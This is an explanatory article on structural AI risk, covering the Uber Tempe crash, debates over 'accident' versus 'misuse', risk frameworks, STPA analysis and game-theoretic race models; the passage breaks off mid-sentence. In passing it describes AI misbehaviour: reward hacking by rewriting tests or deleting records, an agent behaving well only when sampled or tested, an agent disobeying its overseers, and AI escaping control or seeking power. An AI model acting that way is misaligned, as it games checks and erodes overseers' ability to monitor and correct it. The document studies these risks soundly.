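# How Competition, Distrust and Weak Institutions Combine with Technical Failures in Advanced AI

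## What structural risk is and how it meets technical failure

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from the incentives, relations and institutions around the technology, and would remain largely unchanged if one person or firm behaved differently. Its sources include competition between developers, distrust between governments, and regulators without the staff or legal power to check what companies do. Researchers study these conditions alongside technical faults because the two are often part of the same chain of events. A system can fail in a way its makers did not intend, and commercial or political pressure helps explain why they were running a faulty system or why nobody stepped in.

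Older terms in the field classify harms by their immediate cause. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone. Misuse is unethical use of a system, most clearly by people who mean harm, such as someone who makes a fake video of a politician. Misalignment occurs when a system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not want. It is a form of accident risk, but unlike in an ordinary malfunction, the system may work competently towards the wrong end. One form of misalignment is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score on a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. For example, a coding system rewarded for passing tests might rewrite the tests instead of fixing the code.

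### The argument for looking further back

The idea of structural risk from AI comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay by the AI governance scholars Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). They argue that classifying risks as either "accident" or "misuse" directs attention to the last step in a causal chain, where a system misbehaved or a person abused the technology. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culpable individuals. The chain is usually much longer, and its earlier steps offer more places to intervene.

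The European railway system before the First World War is a historical illustration of structural risk. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but on one prominent but still debated interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped turn a crisis into a general war.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by what would have to change to prevent the harm. Under misuse, it is a malicious person's motives or access, and under accident, it is an engineer's patience, competence or caution. A structural analysis assumes that in many situations changing any single agent would barely change the level of risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

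The first of two questions is how AI changes the incentives of those around it. Nuclear deterrence, for example, depends on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to let it retaliate. If AI helped a rival track missiles and submarines, even a defensively minded state would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, and a war could begin without any AI system malfunctioning or taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer this as an illustration and leave open how plausible it is.

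The other question is how existing incentives change what people do with AI. For example, Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, knew that autonomous weapons carry a serious accident risk but still expected the United States to build them if adversaries gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Legislatures, agencies and courts can change such incentives for everyone in a country at once if they have the resources and competence, but no authority can do the same between countries.

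### The Tempe crash

The essay's main example of incentives shaping a technical failure is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Commentators first blamed the car's brittle vision software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe reply that the car detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately disabled it. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the self-driving unit.

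That account predates the official findings by nine months. In May 2018 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, had released only a preliminary report. Based on that report, the broadcaster KQED said the sensors had detected a woman about six seconds before impact, which was likely enough time for the car to brake. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a second-by-second record that changes the account of what happened.

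| Seconds before impact | What the software took the pedestrian for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then by turns unknown object and vehicle | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
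| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected an object early enough, but the software never identified it as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not tell that the object was moving steadily across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* called this a "cascade of poor design decisions". The commentators who had blamed the vision software were therefore much closer to the truth than Zwetsloot and Dafoe allowed.

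The car had two emergency braking systems, one from Volvo and one from Uber. Volvo's switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the car's brake module could not prioritize between competing commands. Uber's software could brake fairly hard, but it waited one second after detecting an emergency before braking, because Uber was worried about false alarms. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not use it to reduce the force of the impact.

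These technical reasons were genuine, but Volvo's brake might still have prevented the collision. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing, its engineers had moved their radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority. Uber had put its cars on public roads without first doing this work, which could be done in nine months.

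The evidence of career and market pressure comes from Uber employees who spoke to journalists; the NTSB report does not mention it. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (Templeton, 2018) summarises a Business Insider investigation, which reported that the team received an order to make the ride smoother before a demonstration for the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. The team was allowed no more than one silly mistake per demonstration, and the survival of the whole project seemed to depend on the result. Templeton nevertheless doubts that "disabled" is the right word for the brake, since a team cannot use a brake that keeps firing at phantom obstacles.

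The false alarms fit what the test drivers went through. Business Insider reports that one driver was jerked about so violently for three hours that his head pounded and his vision blurred. The outlet says its article *'We have screwed up'* relied on half a dozen people who worked at Uber on the day of the crash, and that it checked their accounts against emails and internal documents. The head of the unit dismissed the story as sensational. Khosrowshahi denied that it accurately reflected the unit but conceded that "we have screwed up". The claim about motive is plausible on this evidence but contested. An engineer can also have both a sound technical reason and a career reason for the same decision.

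The official report documents other social causes much better. Uber had originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events. In autumn 2017 it cut this to one, which it told the NTSB let it increase the number of test vehicles. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change helped to double the miles that a pair of drivers could log. On the night of the crash, the sole operator was streaming a television show and looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the collision. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Fortune (2018) reports that days before the crash, an operations manager, Robbie Miller, emailed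 executives that the unit needed to work on "a culture rooted in safety".

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and operator oversight as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also faulted the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's oversight of testing. The state required no application from a company testing with a person in the car. The federal government invited companies to submit safety self-assessments but did not require them. Only 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

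The Tempe crash is therefore still a joint pathway, a chain of causes leading to harm in which at least one link is social and at least one is technical. How structural it was depends on whose behavior one imagines changing. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash, but Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year, and people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, so replacing one operator would not have changed the risk much. Uber did lower the risk considerably after the crash by restoring the second operator, monitoring operators' attention in real time, keeping Volvo's brake active and cutting its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. That counts against treating the crash as purely structural. But when the NTSB reported in November 2019, any other developer could still test in Arizona the way Uber had before the crash.

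### The quarrel over the word "accident"

The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, said in a statement attached to the report that the crash was "not an accident", because it was predictable and avoidable. AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about far larger harms. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects to sorting existential risks, such as human extinction, into these two categories. Krueger argues that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and that the word suggests an unpredictable effect and absolves developers who should have known better. "Misuse" suggests a villain, but in Krueger's view almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and most people are merely selfish enough to accept some risk to it for a large personal benefit.

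Several researchers replied that the word "accident" does not excuse those responsible. John Wentworth associates industrial accidents with painfully obvious risks that nobody mitigated. Rohin Shah pointed out that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can suggest that no person or organisation was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, and to overlook the incentives to be less careful. Rob Bensinger objected to using "recklessness" instead, because researchers who do not feel reckless at work will conclude that the warning is meant for someone else.

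The dispute is partly about connotation. Steven Byrnes wanted terms that distinguish catastrophes an AI's makers intended from those they did not, because newcomers often assume that all talk of AI catastrophe concerns the intended kind. Krueger answered that he objected to the dichotomy more than to either word. Byrnes agreed with that objection and gave an example that fits neither category, in which two countries at war each use AI that does what its generals want, and the systems together kill everyone.

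Law offers a finer scale, set out in an exchange below another post on structural risk. It runs from intent, through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about), down to accident, which nobody could be expected to foresee. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers although its software could not anticipate them, and the NTSB held that a tester in a city should expect people to cross midblock. The agency does not assign fault, but those facts make the harm hard to describe as an accident in this sense. If "accident risk" means only harm from behaviour that nobody intended, it can cover every level below intent and leaves the question of blame open.

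### A matter of degree

That exchange appears below Clarke and Whittlestone's post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. The post repeats the simple version of the Uber story and mistakenly calls the pedestrian a passenger, but its argument does not depend on the example. Clarke and Whittlestone argue that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, because incentives nearly always play some part. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how important structural causes are to a particular risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. Krueger recommends the post as a primer, yet he also asserts that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, which is the kind of claim the post advises against.

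Clarke and Whittlestone accept a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as everyone accepts that its boundaries are vague. Some of their examples require neither malice nor incompetence. In one, capable and well-meaning organisations can stay economically or militarily competitive only by handing more and more control to AI systems, and eventually the systems control the future.

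How much weight the structural causes deserve depends on the evidence on three questions. The first is whether social forces such as competition and distrust make technical failures more likely. The Tempe crash suggests that they can, though a single crash cannot show how often. The second is whether technical failures in turn worsen the social forces, for instance by deepening distrust or making rivals hurry. The third is whether social pressure and technical failure together can exceed response capacity, which is the ability of companies, governments and outside experts to detect, investigate, contain and repair failures in the time available. Uber stopped its cars the day after the crash and Arizona's governor suspended its testing a week later, but the full investigation took twenty months.

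## Frameworks for analysing social and technical causes together

Several frameworks cover both the social and the technical causes of AI failures. Some classify risks by origin, which helps decide who should work on which risks. Others trace how the circumstances around a single system or decision lead to harm, which helps identify where to intervene.

### Classifying risks by what comes first

In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) divides structural risks into three categories. One is the "antecedent structural cause", a social condition that precedes an AI failure. Kilian's example is a race in which developers gain by being first and can move faster by spending less on safety. Under that pressure, a developer might release a misaligned model before testing it thoroughly.

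In an "antecedent AI system cause", by contrast, the technology changes society, and the change creates further risks. Kilian's example is the software that selects content on social media, which may have nudged users towards more predictable and more extreme preferences and so deepened political polarisation. Kilian's evidence for this is thin, since it relies heavily on what is "widely believed".

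The remaining category, "deleterious feedback loops", covers cases in which each change contributes to the next. Companies that fear falling behind release systems sooner and may cut corners on safety. Governments that see AI as a matter of national security invest more public money in it, which intensifies commercial competition and may bring releases forward again. A similar loop occurs between states. China's programme of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, deepened American distrust. The United States then tried to keep advanced chips out of China, which created a black market in chips and sped up China's efforts to make its own.

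The same race appears in two of the three categories, and Kilian concedes that sorting risks this way is a "chicken-and-egg problem". The categories are most useful as prompts for further analysis. An analyst who finds a structural cause of a failure should then check whether the failure will strengthen that cause.

Kilian also draws the connections as a causal loop diagram. An arrow has a plus sign if more of one thing leads to more of another, and a minus sign if it leads to less. A loop reinforces itself when a rise in any of its variables leads to a further rise in that same variable, which happens whenever the loop has an even number of minus signs. Suppose disinformation lowers public trust, and governments respond to low trust by deploying AI systems that spread counter-messages, which add to the confusion. This loop has two minus signs, one from disinformation to trust and one from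 trust to counter-messages, so it reinforces itself. Dashed lines mark technical failures that such loops could cause, including misaligned systems and AI agents that copy themselves and adapt without human help.

To study these loops, Kilian proposes a sequence of steps. Analysts would first compile an index of structural risk from four groups of measures:

- how fast AI advances and spreads
- how deeply companies and armed forces build it into their work
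- whether AI policy is getting better or worse
- how far people and organisations depend on AI

An index would put every measure on a common scale, such as 1 to 100, with experts scoring press reports and other qualitative material. It could then set the starting conditions for an agent-based model, a simulation in which each company, state or malicious actor follows simple rules. After hundreds or thousands of runs under different rules, analysts would write up the range of outcomes as scenarios. Officials, executives and military planners would then play through the scenarios in wargames.

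This is a research agenda, and Kilian reports no results from it. A simulation can reveal unexpected consequences of its rules, but the modeller has to supply those rules, including how much testing a firm skips when a rival pulls ahead. Kilian acknowledges that the index would track social forces but not quantify any specific risk.

### How races, weak organisations and technical failures feed each other

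*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and "rogue AIs" that escape human control. Most of the paper treats the four separately, but a closing discussion connects them through imagined scenarios.

In one scenario, a company racing its competitors saves money on information security. One of its systems leaks, and a malicious actor obtains it. In another, intense competition and a weak safety culture lead a research team to mistake general advances in capability for advances in safety. The team's work speeds up development, which leaves less time to learn how to control the resulting models. Faster development also intensifies the competition, so developers put even less effort into control. The sequence ends in loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control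 and regaining it is very difficult or impossible.

In a military scenario, by contrast, competition between armed forces makes AI weapons more powerful and more autonomous, so a loss of control would kill more people even if it were no more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues regard control as a problem inherent in the technology that needs a greater share of technical work than the other three, and they do not conclude that social remedies would be enough.

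Such loops can also form among the organisations that use AI. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) considers governments and companies that use language models for policy and strategy planning. The problems are so opaque that the advice is hard to check. Because errors go unnoticed, users trust the tool too much and see less reason to pay for oversight, and weaker oversight leads to more use. Other organisations then take wide adoption as proof that the tool works.

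Pilditch argues that the harm from making decisions with a faulty tool grows faster than the number of decisions, because people lose the skill to do the work themselves and many organisations end up making the same mistake. When Pilditch wrote, there was little evidence that language models could do this work well. They have improved greatly since, but harm can still grow this way as long as some errors remain and users cannot see them.

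Researchers disagree about where competition belongs in a classification of AI risks. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a source of risk in its own right. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, instead list it among several "risk amplifiers", along with accidents, corporate indifference, coordination failures and unpredictability. These make all three of their main categories of risk (misuse, misalignment and systemic risk) more likely and more severe. The amplifier idea suits joint pathways well because a race does harm by acting on something else, such as a testing schedule. But it may mislead by suggesting that competitive pressure raises every risk by a similar amount, which nobody has shown.

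### What Google DeepMind leaves out

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI that performs at the level of the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It lists structural risks as one of four areas of risk, alongside misuse, misalignment and mistakes, but the plan covers only misuse and misalignment.

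Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where no single change to a person's behaviour, a system's alignment or a system's safety controls would have prevented the harm. They leave these risks out of scope because each one often needs its own remedy, and because many need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot easily create.

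The narrower scope has advantages. Shah and colleagues group risks by the remedies they call for, so each part of the plan leads to work that a developer can do and check. A company can restrict access to a model, monitor its users or change its training, and then test whether the measure worked. It cannot test an international agreement in the same way. Shah and colleagues also point out that technical work can help governments. If developers learn to train a model to follow any specification, a regulator can require them to meet a particular one.

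However, the definition excludes most joint pathways from the structural category. Suppose a company in a race releases a misaligned model because it had no time to test it. Better alignment in that one system would have prevented the harm, so the case counts as misalignment and the classification leaves out the race. The Uber crash would not count as structural either, since an attentive operator would probably have prevented it. Dafoe, who also co-wrote the DeepMind plan, used a looser test with Zwetsloot, asking whether changing one agent would much alter the risk. By that test, the crash was partly structural.

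The plan also depends on conditions it does not cover. A company under pressure may not allow enough time for monitoring and stress tests. Shah and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom on safety" and call for broader agreement on standards. They exclude mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. That reasoning holds only while organisations keep up their safety practices. Normalisation of deviance wears those practices down, as an organisation comes to treat breaches of its safety norms as normal because no disaster has followed. Shah and colleagues accept that many real cases will mix several areas, and they leave remedies for particular combinations to future work.

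### Remedies that help with one risk and worsen another

Separating technical remedies from social ones can also hide conflicts between them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that better alignment can increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical AI that is superior to humans at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would reliably follow the orders of the people in charge of it, which is what they would need if they wanted to subjugate everyone else.

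The same conflict arises with current techniques. Training on human feedback makes a model more helpful, including to people with dangerous aims, although developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. A developer's staff, a government that coerces them, or a thief who steals the model can use alignment techniques to replace the model's goals with worse ones. Some safety researchers want AI to be "corrigible", meaning that people can correct it after it is built, but people with bad intentions could then redirect it too.

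Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the trade-off is inevitable. An AGI with a firm goal of resisting misuse might succeed. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs, may reduce misuse without making the model easier to redirect.

They call a social measure that lowers one risk without raising the other a "uniform improvement", and their main example is slowing the race to develop AI. Competition encourages reckless development of every kind, while a slower pace gives regulators time to steer the technology and adapt to its effects. Independent risk assessments before deployment and clear liability for harm may also lower both risks. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that a developer needs to run or retrain it, is harder to judge because it gives more people the chance to misuse the model but also helps independent safety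 researchers and prevents a few companies from monopolising the technology.

They take this as a tentative reason to put more weight on social measures than on narrow technical ones. Their argument rests on plausibility, since they measured neither risk, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative". It also applies only to easing the race as a whole, because a single developer that slows down may just hand the lead to a less careful rival.

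### Tracing failures of control

Classifications suggest which causes to look for, but they do not show how the causes combine in a particular system. To analyse this, engineers in safety-critical industries use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find how inadequate control and feedback between people, organisations and machines could cause accidents. Unlike many older methods, which focus on broken parts, STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly.

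*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA, a method based on the STAMP theory of accidents, to AI. In its worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read the chats of terrorism suspects. The agent flags any conversation in which someone seems to be planning a bombing, and human officers decide how to respond.

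Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. Here the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bomb threat.

The second step is to draw the control structure. Human overseers are the controller. They can retune the agent, change the terms it looks for or take it out of service. They get feedback by sampling flagged and unflagged chats, and by comparing the agent's flags with threats they hear about from other sources. Their mental picture of how the agent behaves is called a process model in STPA, and many failures begin when that picture is wrong.

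Next, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which take four forms:

- A necessary action is missing, as when the overseers leave an inadequate agent in service.
- Someone takes an action that was not needed. The overseers might update an agent that was working well and introduce new errors.
- The timing is wrong, for instance because the overseers withdraw the agent too late.
- An action lasts for the wrong length of time. The overseers might withdraw the agent but return it to service while it is still unsafe.

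The last step is to find out why each unsafe action might happen. Some of the causes Barrett and colleagues suggest are technical. The agent might predict which chats the overseers will sample and behave well only in those. If its training placed a high value on privacy, it might withhold flags that would identify people. Others are organisational. An approval process might delay an update while the plotters change their code words, or overseers might come to depend on the agent so much that they stop correcting its mistakes.

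Some causes are both social and technical. Suppose the overseers order the agent to flag every use of a certain word. The agent does not comply, because the resulting false alarms would swamp the officers. The overseers see only disobedience, so they force the change through, which makes the officers more likely to miss a plot. The overseers' decision is reasonable given what they know, but they do not know why the agent disobeyed.

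Barrett and colleagues studied a simple case in which humans control one AI system already in operation. They left out people who deliberately subvert control and interactions between several AI systems. They also gave little attention to the managers and regulators above the overseers, though they noted that safety limits may be missing because AI develops faster than regulation. A race would act mainly through those higher layers. STPA can include them, since analysts can model operators, executives and regulators in one control structure, with each controlling the layer below. Barrett and colleagues did not compare STPA with other methods or claim that it finds every hazard, and they left open whether it would work for AI far more capable than its controllers.

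### Pathways, barriers and the capability-control gap

Unlike STPA, which works backwards from a loss, a pathway model follows a scenario forwards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) models six risks this way: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each model first specifies a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event that releases it and a consequence. A flowchart then fills in the steps between them.

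For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work, the event is that it displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy. Most people welcome capable AI, so Chin places the remedies late in this pathway, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs. For biological weapons, remedies can come earlier, such as limiting what the design software can do.

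Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one agent or several cause it, and whether the causes form a linear chain or loops. Assigning these labels takes a lot of judgement. Chin writes that gradual loss of control may be either a direct or a second-order effect, but lists it as direct in the summary table. The flowcharts can also miss pathways that span more than one risk. Chin places an AI race under geopolitical risk, where it leads to tension and then war, and treats sudden loss of control as a separate, linear risk caused by a single agent. An analyst who wants to know whether a race makes loss of control more likely has to connect the two.

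*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) pays more attention to the barriers between an AI hazard and a permanent catastrophe. For the catastrophe to happen, the hazard must have serious effects in the world, the effects must spread, and people must fail to stop them. Civilisation must then suffer on a large scale and fail to recover. The paper argues that each step needs its own evidence, so a demonstration that a model can misbehave supports only the beginning of this sequence. In its account, competition often acts through other causes of harm. It can affect how carefully a company evaluates a system, how much access the system gets and how willing the company is to join others in stopping it.

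They describe the overall problem as a capability-control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the relevant capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Social causes can affect both terms, since a race may speed up capability while taking time and staff away from control.

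The equation is shorthand, because nobody has a common scale for the two quantities. A single score could also hide a serious weakness in one safeguard if others improved. The direction of change doesn't show whether a system is safe, since it may still have an adequate margin as the gap widens or remain unsafe as the gap narrows.

A related idea, control lag, uses quantities that are easier to measure. It compares the usual time between important changes to a system with the time people need to assess a change and respond to it. A company that changes its agent every four weeks but needs six weeks to assess each change has a control lag. This need not be dangerous if existing restrictions cover the change or if the company waits for the assessment, though a company in a race has more to lose by waiting.

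### One release decision, traced twice

An invented case shows how the two tracing methods complement each other. A company plans to release an AI agent that manages customers' databases. When a rival announces that it will launch a similar product in ten days, the company brings its own launch forward and cuts testing from three weeks to one. On long tasks, the agent sometimes deletes records that it should have repaired, a form of reward hacking that arose because its training rewarded it for leaving no errors in the database.

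In an STPA analysis, the loss is the permanent destruction of customers' data. The hazard is an agent that can delete records without reliable limits. The controller is the company's release board, which decides on the release date, the agent's permissions and any suspension, using test results and customers' reports as feedback. The chief executive is above the board and sets the timetable, and a regulator may be above the chief executive. The rival is outside this structure but influences it through the chief executive. The board could fail in any of the four ways.

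| Unsafe action | What the board does | Possible technical cause | Possible social cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does not delay the release | The agent behaves better when it recognises a test | The chief executive has fixed the date to match the rival's |
| Not needed | Lets the agent delete records | The tests covered editing but not deletion | Sales staff have promised full automation |
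| Wrong time | Suspends the agent a week after the first reports | The logs do not show who deleted a record | Complaints go to sales staff instead of engineers |
| Wrong length | Ends a two-week trial after three days | The fault appears only in long tasks, which few trial users run | Investors expect early sales figures |

Each row suggests a rule. For example, the board might grant only permissions that the tests covered, or require complaints about lost data to go straight to the engineers. Some of these rules would work even if the race continued.

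A pathway diagram of the same case is simpler and brings out the order of events:

```
Rival announces its launch
|
+-- Company shortens testing
|     -> testers miss the fault
|     -> agent deletes records
|
+-- Company moves incident staff to the launch
      -> nobody reads customers' reports for two days
      -> backup copies expire

Both branches together -> customers lose data for good
```

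The diagram shows that the rival's announcement both caused the company to overlook the fault and slowed its response, which is easy to miss in the table. The STPA analysis, unlike the diagram, shows who had the authority to stop the release and what they knew.

### One pressure, two failures

The announcement in this example is a common cause, meaning one condition that makes several failures more likely at once. The failures are therefore not independent, and a calculation with made-up numbers shows why this matters.

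Suppose a release has a 10 percent chance of a serious technical failure, and the company's response also has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the two are independent, both fail in 0.10 × 0.10, or 1 percent, of releases. Now suppose competitive pressure is present in half of all releases and raises each chance from 2 to 18 percent, and that the two failures are independent at each level of pressure.

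| Situation | Technical failure | Failed response | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Pressure | 18% | 18% | 3.24% |
| Average, with pressure half the time | 10% | 10% | 1.64% |
| Independent failures, for comparison | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Each safeguard's average chance of failure is the same as before, but both now fail together 64 percent more often because pressure affects both at the same time. If pressure is present half the time, and each safeguard's chance of failure is p + d with pressure and p − d without it, the chance that both fail is p² + d². Here that is 0.01 + 0.0064, or 0.0164.

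A company that reviewed its testing and its incident response separately would find a 10 percent failure rate in each and have no reason for alarm. Because the two failures tend to occur together, the company would see something go wrong in 18.36 percent of releases, slightly less than the 19 percent expected if the failures were independent. But nine in ten technical failures would happen under pressure, so after a technical failure, the chance that the response also fails would be 16.4 percent instead of 10 percent.

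Adding safeguards helps less than it seems to if the same pressure weakens all of them. With a third safeguard of the same kind, all three would fail in about 0.29 percent of releases, nearly three times the 0.1 percent expected if they failed independently. Rare but severe pressure can be worse. If it were present in only a tenth of releases but raised each safeguard's chance of failure from 5 percent to 55 percent, the average chance would again be 10 percent, but two safeguards would both fail in 3.25 percent of releases.

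In the same example, better engineering that halved the technical failure rate both with and without pressure would also halve the chance that both failures occur, to 0.82 percent. Removing the pressure would cut that chance to 0.04 percent, because testing and response would both improve. This comparison assumes that pressure causes the difference and that somebody can remove it.

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this pattern from propagation, where one failure causes another. If the faulty agent also erased the logs that engineers needed, the technical failure would itself impair the response, and the joint figure would be higher than 1.64 percent. They also point out that a link between failures does not by itself change the expected total loss. If each failure causes a fixed loss, two in the same week cause the same total loss as two a year apart. The expected total changes when simultaneous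 failures do extra damage, as they may when they overwhelm response capacity.

None of these frameworks comes with measured values for such a calculation. Kilian's arrows show whether one factor increases or decreases another, but not by how much, and Chin assigns no probabilities to any step. STPA lists possible causes without showing how often each occurs. To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need to know how often developers work under strong pressure, how much that pressure changes the failure rate of each safeguard, and whether one failure makes another more likely.

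Comparing companies would not easily settle this, because the companies under the most pressure may also have the most capable models, which can fail in new ways regardless of the testing schedule. The direction of an effect can also be uncertain. Sienicki and Sienicki note that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change a company's incentives.

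## Mathematical models of races between developers

Researchers use race models to work out how much safety developers would give up under competition, given their incentives. The models use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The modeller lists each player's options and what each outcome is worth to that player, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can still leave every player worse off than some other set of choices would.

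### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI, and several later models extend it. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

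A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, dropping every precaution makes up for only a tenth of the range of ability. If μ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest one by being careless.

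The calculation is simplest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose n teams all choose the same s, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

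s = μ / (en)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the race for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
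|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes all three races more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it would lose if it were careful. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster.

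In this model, ignorance of capabilities is never more dangerous than private or public knowledge of them, but either kind of knowledge can be riskier than the other. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if capabilities are private and 67 percent if they are public. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private and ability matters a lot. At μ = 10 and enmity 1, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

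Enmity measures how bad it is to lose the race compared with how bad a disaster would be. If the disaster gets worse and nothing else changes, enmity falls and the teams become more careful. This effect matters for later models.

### Why a worse catastrophe might not deter anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Two players are each deciding when to deploy AGI. The prize for a system that works is V, and the chance that it is safe is p (Tan writes π). A catastrophe costs each player D, whoever caused it. The player who deploys first, the leader, pays an entry cost I. The other player, the follower, pays nothing and gets a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are:

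Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

A player deploys as soon as leading is worth at least as much as following. To find that point, set the two payoffs equal:

(1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I = SpV − (1 − p)D

The term (1 − p)D appears on both sides and drops out. What remains is (1 − 2S)pV = I, so the prize that triggers deployment is

V = I / ((1 − 2S)p)

Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". The size of the catastrophe has no influence on when the players deploy, though it does affect whether deploying is worthwhile. The leader's expected payoff is positive only if

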